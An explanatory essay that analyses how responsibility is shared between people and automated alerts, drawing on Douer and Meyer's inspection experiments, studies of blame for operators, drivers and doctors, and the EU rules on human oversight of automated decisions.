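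The reasonableness score depends on the units of the payoffs. If the factory multiplied all its points by ten, her decision would be as good or bad as before, but its reasonableness would fall from 40 percent to about 0.01 percent. The payoffs in the 2023 example are ten times the factory's. Douer and Meyer note that most of their scores are close to either 0 or 100 percent and attribute this to the exponential formula. An investigator can rely on the score to identify the better choice, but the size of the score means little without an agreed way to set the units.

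### Was there a better way to decide?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, compare the risk of a bad outcome under a chosen way of working with the risk under an alternative:

blameworthiness = max(0, risk under the chosen way − risk under the alternative)

They then reduce the result if the chosen way saves money or effort.

Unlike the human share, this measure reflects whether departing from the light helped. Compared with the best use of the light, shifting the cutoffs only to ±1 adds 2.3 percentage points to the inspector's risk of a mistake. Ignoring the light adds 18.6 points, and tossing a coin adds 37.8. Always following the light adds 0.3 points, which the inspector might well accept to save effort.

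An inspector's blameworthiness depends on the alternative her work is compared with. If the alternative is working without a light, an inspector with cutoffs of ±1 has no blameworthiness, even though she under-uses the light, because she makes far fewer mistakes with it than she would alone.

Qi and colleagues assign responsibility for individual mistakes in a system where an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. In their scheme, if the person working alone would have avoided the mistake, the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases are responsible. If the person would have made the same mistake, she is responsible for the cases she received, and the AI and the designer are responsible for the cases the AI decided. Asking the person would not have changed the outcome in that last group, but Qi and colleagues justify holding the AI and the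 designer responsible by the standard that an AI should always consider asking for help. This part of their scheme is therefore closer to role responsibility than to causal responsibility.

The scheme fits alerts less well, because the person decides every case. Of the 489 defects that the inspector misses at her best cutoffs, she would have rejected about 309 without the light. By the scheme's test those mistakes were avoidable, but she was right to follow the light, because it also led her to reject about 1,054 defects that she would have missed on her own.

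## When does under-use give the human too large a share?

A person who gives too little weight to a good alert always has a larger share in the decision than she would under the best rule, but the difference can be tiny or very large. Douer and Meyer measured this difference in two experiments with the rectangle task.

### Two groups of students and two lights

In the first experiment, 60 students played the quality inspector. Half had a d′ of 1 and half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student used both a light with a d′ of 1 and a light with a d′ of 2.3, and half of each group started with the better light.

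The students judged 100 items with each light. The first 50 were for practice, and Douer and Meyer analysed the second 50, of which 20 were defective. Each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds, so the students had plenty of time to look. They received 40 shekels (about 12 dollars), and a higher score improved their chances in a draw for another 100 shekels.

| Student's d′ | Light's d′ | Human share, best | Human share, observed | Cutoff difference, best | Cutoff difference, observed | Effective sensitivity, best | Effective sensitivity, observed |
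|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Students who were poor at judging lengths but had a good light (second row) took a share almost four times what it should have been. Their effective sensitivity (d′) was 2.0, which corresponds to about 84 percent correct decisions. The light alone has a d′ of 2.3 and is right 87.5 percent of the time.

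The students responded to the quality of the light, but too weakly. When the poor judges moved from the worse light to the better one, their cutoff difference should have grown by 2.3 but grew by only 0.8. For the good judges, it should have grown by 1.0 but grew by only 0.4. Both groups made less than half of the adjustment they should have. *Leaving money on the table* found the same weak response in a different task.

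### What the excess consists of

The excess share is mostly another way of describing the small cutoff difference, so the two measures are not independent evidence of under-use. If one person used the students' average cutoffs in each row, placed at equal distances from the midpoint, her shares would be about 79, 46, 87 and 56 percent, all within four points of what Douer and Meyer observed.

The human share also counts slips as part of the person's contribution. An inspector who used the best cutoffs but pressed the wrong button on 3 percent of items would have a share of 27 percent instead of 12. With slips on 8 percent of items, her share would be about 45 percent, close to the observed value. But slips that frequent would reduce her effective sensitivity to about 1.8, below the 2.0 that the students reached. So slips may explain some of the excess, but are unlikely to explain most of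 it.

The cutoffs explain the effective sensitivities less well. The same person with average cutoffs would reach about 1.3, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9 in the four rows. The students did worse in all four, even in the third, where their cutoff difference was exactly right. Differences between students could have lowered the averages, and students may also have judged the lengths less precisely than the overlap of the curves allowed.

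Douer and Meyer could not check how well the students judged unaided, because the students never judged items without a light. The d′ values of 1 and 2.3 describe only the rectangles. A student also has to see each length and remember how it compares with earlier ones, so the student's own d′ may be lower. If the poor judges had a d′ of 0.8, their best share with the good light would be about 4 percent instead of 12, and the excess would be larger than the table shows.

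### A light set for a different factory

An engineer may set an alert to reflect priorities that differ from the user's. According to Douer and Meyer's 2018 model, the user should then keep a larger share of the responsibility, even if the alert is much more sensitive than she is. The second experiment tested this prediction with 30 new students.

All of these students had a d′ of 1, and both lights had a d′ of 2.3. The matched light was the better one from the first experiment, with a β of 1. The mismatched light had a β of 0.03, so it turned red on much weaker evidence. That setting would suit a factory that lost 99 points per missed defect, but the students lost only 2.

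| | Matched light | Mismatched light |
|---|---|---|
| Red for defective items | 87% | 99.6% |
| Red for intact items | 13% | 65% |
| Red lights that are right | 82% | 51% |
| Green lights that are right | 91% | 99% |
| Human share, best | 12% | 73% |
| Human share, observed | 43% | 85% |
| Cutoff after red, best | −1.95 | −0.4 |
| Cutoff after red, observed | −1 | −0.1 |
| Cutoff after green, best | 1.95 | 4.6 |
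| Cutoff after green, observed | 1 | 0.6 |
| Effective sensitivity, best | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Effective sensitivity, observed | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A red light from the mismatched device raises the probability of a defect only from 40 to 51 percent, so the inspector should judge most of those items by their length. That is why her best share is 73 percent. She can work this out just by noticing that red lights are wrong about half the time, without knowing the engineer's priorities.

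With the matched light, the students' share was again more than 30 points too large. Their cutoff difference and effective sensitivity were also the same as in the first experiment, 2.0 in both cases. The main result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one sample, although the same researchers ran both experiments with the same task at the same university.

It is right for the inspector to take a large share when the light is mismatched, but even with perfect use of that light she would be right only about 75 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent with the matched light. Training her to follow the mismatched light more closely after red would make her decisions worse, while resetting the light could improve them a great deal.

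A user might not find the right alert threshold herself. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017) gives two reasons: users react strongly to false alarms, and the information they would need is hard to collect.

How much a mismatch matters depends on the device's sensitivity. In Douer and Meyer's model, the person has a very large share of the responsibility if the device is only a third as sensitive as she is, whatever its setting. If the device is one and a half times as sensitive as she is, and neither is very sensitive, a mismatch raises her best share more than it would with a device three times as sensitive. A highly sensitive device remains informative even when its setting suits someone else.

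### Why the cutoff difference misleads here

The students used the mismatched light much worse than the matched one, judging by the cutoff difference. With the mismatched light, they kept their two cutoffs 0.7 apart instead of 5.0, a shortfall of 4.3. The shortfall with the matched light was only 1.9. The human share suggests the opposite, since it was 31 points too large with the matched light and 12 with the mismatched one.

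Douer and Meyer attribute the conflict to how often each colour appeared. The mismatched light was red in about 80 percent of trials, and when it was red, the students' cutoff was only 0.3 from the best one. Almost all of the shortfall came from the green lights, which appeared in the other 20 percent. With the matched light, the students' cutoffs were off by 0.95 on every trial.

The cutoff difference is also misleading because very few items are long enough to fall between the higher cutoffs. After a green light from the mismatched device, the best cutoff is 4.6, but a student who moved hers from 0.6 to 2 would gain about 96 percent of the points she could gain by moving it to 4.6. The remaining 2.6 standard deviations make up more than half of the 4.3 shortfall but barely affect her score.

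Still, someone with the students' average cutoffs would reject about 14 percent of the items with a green light, although 99 percent of those items were intact. Over 50 items, she would lose about 2.8 points this way and another 0.9 through the small error after a red light. The total, about 3.7 points, is more than the 2.7 she would lose with cutoffs of ±1 and the matched light. The students' effective sensitivity also fell short by slightly more with the mismatched light, 0.4 compared with 0.3 with the matched light.

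The human share takes account of how often each colour appears, which Douer and Meyer see as an advantage. This makes it a better summary of who determined the decisions, but it does not measure how serious the mistakes were. An employer who looked only at the excess share would conclude that the students used the matched light worse, although they probably lost more points by misusing the other one.

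### A correlation of 0.98

The best share and the observed share had a correlation of 0.98 across the six group averages in the two experiments. Douer and Meyer take this as evidence that their model can predict what people do, except for a bias when poor judges have a very good light.

A correlation this high shows that the observed shares rose and fell with the best ones, but the observed shares could still have been too large or too small. If every student's share had been 10 points larger, the correlation would have been the same.

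The straight line that best fits the six averages is

observed share = 37 + 0.58 × best share

with both shares in percent. If people behaved as the best rule requires, the first number would be 0 and the second would be 1. Instead, the best shares range from 12 to 87 percent and the observed ones only from 43 to 85. The line predicts too large a share for every best share below about 88 percent, and the excess grows as the best share falls. A designer could use this line to correct the model's forecasts for similar tasks, but six averages from one laboratory are a thin basis for it, and two of the six come from the same combination of student and light.

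The model also looks more accurate in some conditions because people could not err by much. The last column below gives the share for someone who ignores the light completely.

| Student's d′ and light | Best share | Observed share | Share if she ignores the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light of 1 | 69% | 77% | 99% |
| 1, light of 2.3 (first experiment) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| 1, light of 2.3 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 94% |
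| 1, mismatched light of 2.3 | 73% | 85% | 98% |
| 2.3, light of 1 | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| 2.3, light of 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 77% |

Ignoring the light would put a good judge with a poor light 7 points above her best share, and a poor judge with a good light 82 points above hers. In every row except the fifth, the students were between a quarter and a half of the way from the best share to the share of someone who ignores the light. Poor judges with the good light were about 40 percent of the way there, much like good judges with the same light. So the bias that Douer and Meyer treat as an exception may be the usual under-use, which affects the share most when a poor judge has a good light.

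### Did the students overrate themselves?

Douer and Meyer conclude from the cutoffs that the poor judges overestimated their own ability relative to the good light's. An inspector with a d′ of 1 who combined evidence perfectly would choose cutoffs of ±1 if she thought she was right 83 percent of the time on her own, when the true figure is 69 percent. But she would choose the same cutoffs if she judged her own accuracy correctly and thought the light was right only 73 percent of the time. She might also judge both correctly and move her cutoffs too little, as people also do in tasks without an alert.

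The students' ratings of both abilities provide a more direct test. After using each light, they rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the light could tell intact items from faulty ones, and that they could do so without it. In the first experiment, the better light received an average of 5.4, while the poor judges gave themselves 4.5. In the second, the matched light received 5.9 and the students gave themselves 4.1. Both groups evidently knew that the light was better than they were.

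This doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a student who thought she was right 83 percent of the time would still rank herself below a light that was right 87.5 percent of the time. The poor judges may have overrated themselves, since they gave themselves a rating of 4.5 and the light with the same d′ of 1 received only 3.9. The good judges gave themselves 5.3, close to the 5.4 for the light that matched their ability.

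Other ratings are evidence against overconfidence. The students did not reliably rate their own ability higher after using the better light in either experiment. In the second, they rated themselves 4.1 with the matched light and 4.2 with the mismatched one, although their effective sensitivity was twice as high with the matched light. If they had credited themselves with the light's successes, they should have rated themselves higher with the better light, because they saw after every item whether their decision was right, and with a good light most of their decisions were.

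The ratings are too crude to decide the matter. A 5 for a light need not mean the same as a 5 for oneself, and having already used the other light can change a rating a great deal. Good judges gave the worse light 5.2 if they used it first and 3.1 if they had already used the better one. Douer and Meyer write in the abstract of the published version that perceptions of ability also influenced what students did with each light. But the students gave their ratings after using the light, so their behaviour could equally have influenced the ratings.

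If people move their cutoffs too little, that explains the results without any false belief, and the evidence for this explanation is much broader. Meyer and Kuchar cite studies that found people doing this in industrial inspection, when reading dental images and when detecting military targets. Overconfidence may have added to the poor judges' excess share, but these two experiments don't show that it was the main cause.

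Asking students for percentages would have been more informative than asking them to rate their agreement on a scale. If a student estimated that she would be right 70 percent of the time alone and that the light would be right 87 percent of the time, but still used cutoffs of ±1, overconfidence could not explain her behaviour.

### Conditions for an excessive share

The human share can be far too large only if the best share is small. For that, the alert must be clearly more sensitive than the person and set to suit her priorities and the actual frequency of events. The person must also have the final say and some evidence of her own, and she must move her cutoffs less than the alert's quality justifies.

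If the alert is no better than the person, under-using it still makes her less accurate but adds less to her share of the responsibility. If the alert is much worse than she is, a share of almost 90 percent is correct. If its setting is badly wrong for her, she should often overrule it, even if it is very sensitive.

Improving the alert can make the excess larger. Suppose the factory replaces the inspector's light with one that has a d′ of 3 and is right 93 percent of the time. Her best share falls from 12 to about 2 percent. If she keeps her cutoffs at ±1, her actual share falls only from 46 to 42 percent. She makes fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them comes from overruling a light that was right.

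People do not always under-use a very good alert. Meyer and Kuchar describe an early experiment in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. They generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly reliable, they seemed to follow it more and pay less attention to the sound. Even then, the sound alone was a better guide than the cue, so the human share was probably too small.

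### What students and rectangles leave open

Most of the participants were engineering undergraduates at one Israeli university. They might understand error rates better than most operators, in which case operators would under-use alerts even more, or they might have more confidence in their own measurements. They also had little at stake, since the poor judges could have gained only about 3 points over 50 items by using the good light perfectly, which would hardly have changed their chances in the draw.

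The instructions may have encouraged the students to keep judging for themselves. Douer and Meyer told them that their mission was to rate and compare two lights the factory was thinking of buying. Unlike an inspector who has used the same light for years, someone testing a device has a reason to form her own opinion of each item, even though the feedback alone would have been enough to judge the light.

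The rectangle task also differs from most inspection work, because only length mattered and the light's mistakes were unrelated to the student's. In another experiment described by Meyer and Kuchar, people looked for one longer line among 16, and a cue helped them only when it showed where to look. An alert that points to a place on a scan may therefore affect the human share differently from a light that is only red or green.

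The face-matching results that Bartlett and colleagues analysed show that people under-use aids with complex stimuli too. But those results concern accuracy, and the size of an excess share of responsibility also depends on how the aid's errors overlap with the person's and on what information she has that the aid lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient should have a larger share than a model based on the scan alone would calculate. To tell whether her actual share is too large, researchers would need to measure how well she decides without the alert, which Douer and Meyer did not do even for their students.

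## Do users, onlookers and the law place responsibility where it lies?

The students in Douer and Meyer's two main experiments noticed that they contributed less to a decision when the alert light was more accurate. Their answers show less clearly whether they knew how much they contributed, or knew that it was more than it should have been.

### What users think they contributed

After using each light, the students rated three statements from 1 to 7: that they had used the light to choose an action, that they had relied on it more than on their own ability, and that they could have done about as well without it. Douer and Meyer reversed the first two scores and averaged all three, so a higher number means a student felt she had contributed more. The averages ranged from 2.3 among poor judges with the good light, whose measured share was 43 percent, to 4.9 among good judges with the poor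 light, whose measured share was 85 percent. Across the six group averages, the correlation between ratings and measured shares was 0.94.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their own contribution quite accurately. But the same six ratings correlate even more strongly, at 0.98, with the best shares, which do not depend on what the students did. A student who ignored her own behaviour and rated only how good the light was compared with herself would have produced much the same pattern.

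Many students may have done something like this. Douer and Meyer used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among the variables it might act through. In the first experiment, three measures accounted for 71 percent of the effect that the students' and lights' abilities had on felt contribution. These were the rating of the light, the student's rating of herself and her measured share. The rating of the light accounted for half of that 71 percent, and the other two for about a quarter each. In the second experiment, the three measures accounted for 94 percent of the effect, and the rating of the light made up three-quarters of that.

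These percentages probably exaggerate how much the light's apparent quality mattered. The students rated the light and their own contribution on the same questionnaire, so a generally good impression of the light would affect both answers. The statement about doing as well without the light is also partly a judgement of the light's quality.

Douer and Meyer compared ratings with percentages by normalising both to a common scale. The normalised values were close in the first experiment and identical in the second. This normalisation removes any difference in level, so the values would have matched just as well if every student had felt 20 points less responsible than she was.

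The second experiment had only two averages to compare, one for each light. If Douer and Meyer normalised in the usual way, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread, any two pairs of averages that differ in the same direction become identical. The match therefore shows only that students contributed more with the mismatched light and felt that they did.

Nobody told the students that a 4 meant half, so a literal reading of the scale, with 1 as 0 percent and 7 as 100, may not match what they meant. On that reading, the poor judges in the first experiment, who gave themselves 2.5 with the good light, would have put their share at 25 percent, when it was 46 and should have been 12. Asking the students how often they had gone against the light in the last 50 items would have been more useful, because researchers could have checked the answers against the record.

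### The person watching

Managers and investigators judge these decisions from outside. To compare the outside view with the user's own, Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, gave the rectangle task to 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, an actor pressed the buttons while an observer sat behind and could see each item, the light, the decision and the result. All the actors had rectangles with a d′ of 1, and each pair worked with both the poor light and the good one.

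| | Light with a d′ of 1 | Light with a d′ of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human share, best | 69% | 12% |
| Human share, measured | 81% | 49% |
| Actor's contribution, rated by actors (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Actor's contribution, rated by observers (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

The excess share appeared again, at 37 points with the good light. The actors behaved much like the students who had worked without an audience in the earlier experiment, so being watched made no clear difference.

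The real excess was probably larger. Douer and Meyer give the actors' hit and false-alarm rates under each colour of light, which correspond to a d′ between 0.55 and 0.76. Averaging over students with different cutoffs lowers such figures somewhat, so the actors' d′ was perhaps 0.8, less than the 1 the calculation assumes. Someone with a d′ of 0.8 should have a share of about 4 percent with the good light and 58 percent with the poor one.

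Actors and observers agreed that the actor contributed less with the good light, but observers saw a smaller difference. At the end, both rated which light the actor had relied on more, with 7 meaning the good light by far. Actors averaged 6.2 and observers 5.0.

An observer who sees an actor reject a long item under a red light can't tell whether the length or the colour decided it. The observer can see only when the actor goes against the light, which the published rates imply happens for about 14 items in 50 with the poor light and 7 in 50 with the good one. An observer who didn't keep count could easily miss that difference.

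Douer and Meyer also conclude that actors tended to blame the system for bad outcomes, while observers gave too little weight to what it could do. Most of the evidence comes from the poor light. Actors rated its ability at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3, although it was at least as good as they were. Observers who saw the poor light first rated it 5.0 and the actor 4.4, a difference that could be due to chance. Observers who had already seen the good light rated the poor one only 3.6.

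But Douer and Meyer inferred blame from questionnaire answers about how well the light and the actor could tell items apart, without asking who was to blame for any mistake. With the good light, where the actors' share was furthest from the best one, both groups correctly rated the light above the actor. The observers' error there was modest. They rated the actor's contribution at 3.1, while the actors rated their own at 2.5.

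### Milk and detergent

At a cheese factory in Israel, sensors show when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and a control-room operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated what the operator should do.

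The alerts are right 99.975 percent of the time, while the operators estimated that they correctly remember whether a tank is full 90 percent of the time. If an operator thinks a tank still has milk in it and an alert indicates that it is empty, the tank is 99.8 percent likely to be empty. Flushing a full tank costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750 because it delays production by 15 minutes. The operator should therefore obey every alert, so his best human share is zero.

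Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five employees. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator who answered the questionnaire thought obeying the alert was mostly the right decision and that the operator had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all thought the decision was wrong and held the operator fully or almost fully responsible.

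The supervisor and the two managers were more lenient when the tank in the story held only 400 litres and someone had filled it hours earlier. In the third incident, the operator doubted a correct alert and went to check the tank. Most of the employees approved, but three of them still held him responsible for the delay, so he could be blamed whether or not he obeyed the alert.

The researchers compare this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their situation. They call the answers anecdotal because there was only one person in each role. They also cite the rectangle experiments as evidence that people hold others more responsible than themselves, but the later account of those experiments concludes that students rated others much as they rated themselves. The students rated whether another person "remains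 responsible" for the task, and "responsible" could easily refer to that person's duties rather than their contribution.

The managers were partly right about the first incident. Checking a tank is worthwhile if the chance of a false alert is above about 13 percent. To justify checking, the operator would therefore need evidence roughly 600 times as likely with a full tank as with an empty one, and his ordinary memory is only 9 times as likely. But the shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours. Knowing this might well have been enough to justify checking. The supervisor said the operator should have called him, which would have taken almost no time or effort, but the calculation leaves out that option.

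But as a general policy, checking whenever in doubt would be very expensive. The 30 tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, and an operator whose memory is wrong 10 percent of the time would doubt about 14 of them. Checking those would cost about 10,800 shekels a day, to prevent a loss of about 5,000 shekels a month. An operator who expects managers to blame him for every ruined tank has a reason to check that often, and so to under-use the alert.

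### Blame after a crash

Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position to the operator, but have less time to act. The car drives itself for long periods, but the driver must take over when it signals. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked 250 people to read about a crash in which the car suddenly signalled the driver to take over and the driver failed to do so. In some versions the driver was paying attention, and in others the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind had distracted the driver for seconds or minutes.

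On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and about 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer. They recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash, but this reduced ability did not lead them to hold the driver less responsible or to shift any blame to the manufacturer. A driver whose mind had wandered received about as much blame as one who had chosen to read the news.

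Beckers and colleagues regard this as a mismatch between ability and blame, because people are bad at staying alert while a machine does the work. But they asked participants about responsibility in a broad sense, including legal and role responsibility. A participant could believe that a driver had little chance of avoiding the crash and still answer that watching the road was the driver's job, whether or not it is fair to give anyone that job.

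The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her comparison, the operator takes the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Douer and Meyer suggest that managers may misjudge operators even more than the observers in their study did, because managers are further from the work.

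The term fits an inspector who follows a good light and lets through a defect it missed. It fits less well if she overrules a correct red light because she gives it too little weight. That mistake is her own, and under-use makes such mistakes more common. A manager who counts only the defective items that leave the factory cannot tell the two cases apart.

People do not always blame the human, though. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about the same driving mistakes by a human or a machine, and blamed the machine more. In the three studies in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people judged cases where a human and a machine acted independently and at least one might have broken a norm. Participants blamed whichever had broken the norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. The more they blamed one, the less they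 blamed the other.

These results fit together if people first ask who was supposed to be in control. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants held the supervisor of an AI system more responsible when the system was meant to work under supervision than when it was fully autonomous. An alert is designed to leave the final decision to a person, so its user will usually seem to be in control, however small her share of responsibility would be if she made the best possible use of the alert.

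### Feeling responsible with fewer choices

Some systems go beyond alerts and remove the options they classify as unsafe. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of moral responsibility. In their experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies and had seven seconds to choose an action in each. An AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the six actions on the screen. They could also reject them all, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

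People with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six, with no detectable difference, although the AI had already ruled out four of their options. A free choice among six actions can carry up to 2.6 bits of information and a choice between two at most 1 bit, so the AI had cut the most that people could determine by more than half. Having a choice apparently mattered to them much more than the number of options.

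An inspector with an alert always has two options, so she might feel morally responsible even when she should nearly always follow the light. The students' ratings fell when their light was better, but they were rating how much they had relied on it, not how morally responsible they felt. Nobody in the rectangle experiments rated how guilty they would feel about a missed defect.

Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering choices that make no difference. People would then accept responsibility for outcomes they could not change. The restrictions improved decisions only when they left people only one action, which was also the only condition in which people felt less responsible.

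### Laws that require a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then they can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

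Douer and Meyer argue that an organisation can comply by adding a person who contributes almost nothing. A loan officer whose only information is a computer's recommendation will always follow it. Their most extreme example is a weapons operator in a closed room who presses a button to authorise firing every time a light comes on. The operator's share of responsibility is zero, even though a human makes every decision.

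In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a bank employee makes the final decision. The ruling gives no numerical threshold for "strongly", and the human share could in principle help to set one. But this would make an employee who rightly follows an excellent score look like a legal problem, and one who overrules it at random look like a real decision-maker.

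The EU's AI Act has a more detailed rule, *Article 14*, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people by biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

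This rule does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because the new dates are fixed.

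The factory inspector's light would probably not be covered, because under the new regulation an AI system used only for quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component.

Article 14 requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias but does not mention under-use. An overseer who learned only about automation bias might overrule a good system even more often. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the rule for putting the duty mainly on providers, although task design and working conditions also cause the bias. The article's requirement to understand a system's abilities is more balanced, since someone who knows that a red light is right 82 percent of the time has reason both to follow it more and to doubt it.

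### What the human is for

Oversight can be useful even when the human share is small, because its purposes include catching rare failures as well as improving accuracy on ordinary cases. Suppose a system recommends action in half of all cases and its overseer reverses one recommendation in 1,000. Her share is about 1 percent, but that figure does not reflect how much is at stake in each reversal. If those few reversals stop the system when a sensor has broken or someone has entered the wrong data, they may be worth more than everything else she does.

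This argument depends on the overseer noticing the failure, which requires information that the system lacks and enough time and attention to use it. The weapons operator in the closed room has no such information and no reason to pay attention. A quick way to check when someone last filled a tank would help the dairy operator more than a general instruction to be careful.

Another purpose is to give people someone to appeal to. An applicant who was denied a loan because of a mistake in her records can explain this to an official who can change the decision. This doesn't require the official to review every case beforehand. If the aim is to allow appeals, an employer could let a very accurate system handle routine cases and give its staff more time for disputed ones.

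The law may also require a human to be involved so that someone has to account for the decision. Kupfer and colleagues distinguish accountability, the obligation to explain and justify a decision, from responsibility for carrying out a task. An inspector can reasonably explain why she followed a light that is usually right, and her explanation may be useful even if the light determined nearly everything she did. Her employer is unfair to her if it treats her obligation to explain as proof that she caused the mistake.

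These purposes are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't require her to have a large share in every decision. An inspector who under-uses a good light makes more mistakes than one who uses it perfectly, yet she might impress an auditor looking for real human control. Regulators who took frequent overruling as evidence of good oversight would reward her despite those extra mistakes.

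### Doctors in front of a jury

Fear of a lawsuit could also change how much weight people give to an alert. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI system. The advice was for either standard or non-standard care, the doctor either accepted or rejected it, and the patient was harmed in every version.

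When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, doctors gained no clear advantage by rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

A 2025 experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* is closer to the case of an alert. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked roughly 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist whom a patient was suing for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that an AI system had found the abnormality, some read that the system had also missed it, and some read nothing about AI.

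For the brain bleed, 73 percent sided with the patient if the AI had found it, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it and 56 percent if there was no AI. For the cancer, the figures were 79, 64 and 65 percent. Overruling a correct alarm clearly made the radiologist's position worse. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not reliably improve that position compared with having no AI.

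These mock jurors punished radiologists who did not follow an alarm, but gave little credit to those who relied on the absence of one. A radiologist who wanted to avoid losing in court would therefore follow more alarms but keep searching scans the AI had passed as clear. That could reduce under-use of alarms while leaving radiologists still relying too little on the absence of an alarm.

The pressure may not be strong enough to cause much over-use. Suppose the factory inspector's loss for a missed defect were about one and a half times as large after a red light, roughly the ratio of 73 to 50. Her best cutoff after red would move only from −1.95 to about −2.2, while the students in her position used a cutoff of about −1.

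The radiologist study covers only missed diagnoses, so it does not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm and ordered a needless biopsy. Doctors who fear being sued for this might become more willing to overrule an alarm. Participants in both experiments also decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most disputes never reach a jury. American malpractice law requires doctors to give the care that a reasonable doctor would have given, which does not in itself favour either following or overruling a machine. The mock jurors' responses suggest, though, that doctors are legally safer following the machine when it recommends what doctors usually do or reports something that turns out to be there.

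### Showing people the figures

As a possible remedy, Bernstein and colleagues also told some participants how often the AI's positive findings were wrong. When the radiologist had overruled a correct alarm, this lowered the proportion who sided with the patient from 73 to 49 percent for the brain bleed, but only from 79 to 73 percent for the cancer, which could be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI's negative findings were wrong also helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case when both had missed the bleed. So knowing the AI's error rates can change how onlookers assign responsibility, at least in some cases.

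Douer and Meyer propose giving similar information to users and managers all the time. An operator's screen could show how accurate the person and the system have been, along with the current human share of responsibility. In their study with observers, they suggest periodic reports of sensitivity and specificity (the rate at which the person or system correctly recognises non-events). They tested neither proposal.

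There is some evidence that performance data can help people use aids. Feedback helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students use a good aid, though it did not eliminate under-use in the dot task. In Du and colleagues' experiment, predictive values helped people more than hit and correct-rejection rates (sensitivity and specificity), so those rates may be the wrong figures to display. None of these studies tested whether the information changed how responsible people felt or how managers judged them.

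Showing the human share also has risks. An inspector who sees only that her share is 46 percent may be pleased with it, especially if she wants to contribute. She would also need to see that the best share is 12 percent, and that the light alone would have made fewer mistakes than she did. If her employer set 12 percent as a target, she could meet it by following the light on most items without looking and guessing on the rest. The figure would also be unreliable over a short period, because a good user rarely overrules the light.

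A direct test would not be difficult. After 200 items, an experimenter could show one group of inspectors nothing, a second group the accuracy of the light and of their own decisions, and a third group the same information plus the measured and best shares. Managers could receive the same reports and judge individual mistakes, including some where the inspector rightly followed a light that turned out to be wrong and others where she overruled a light that was right. If the reports worked, inspectors would move their cutoffs outwards, and managers would blame inspectors less for the first kind of mistake than for the second.
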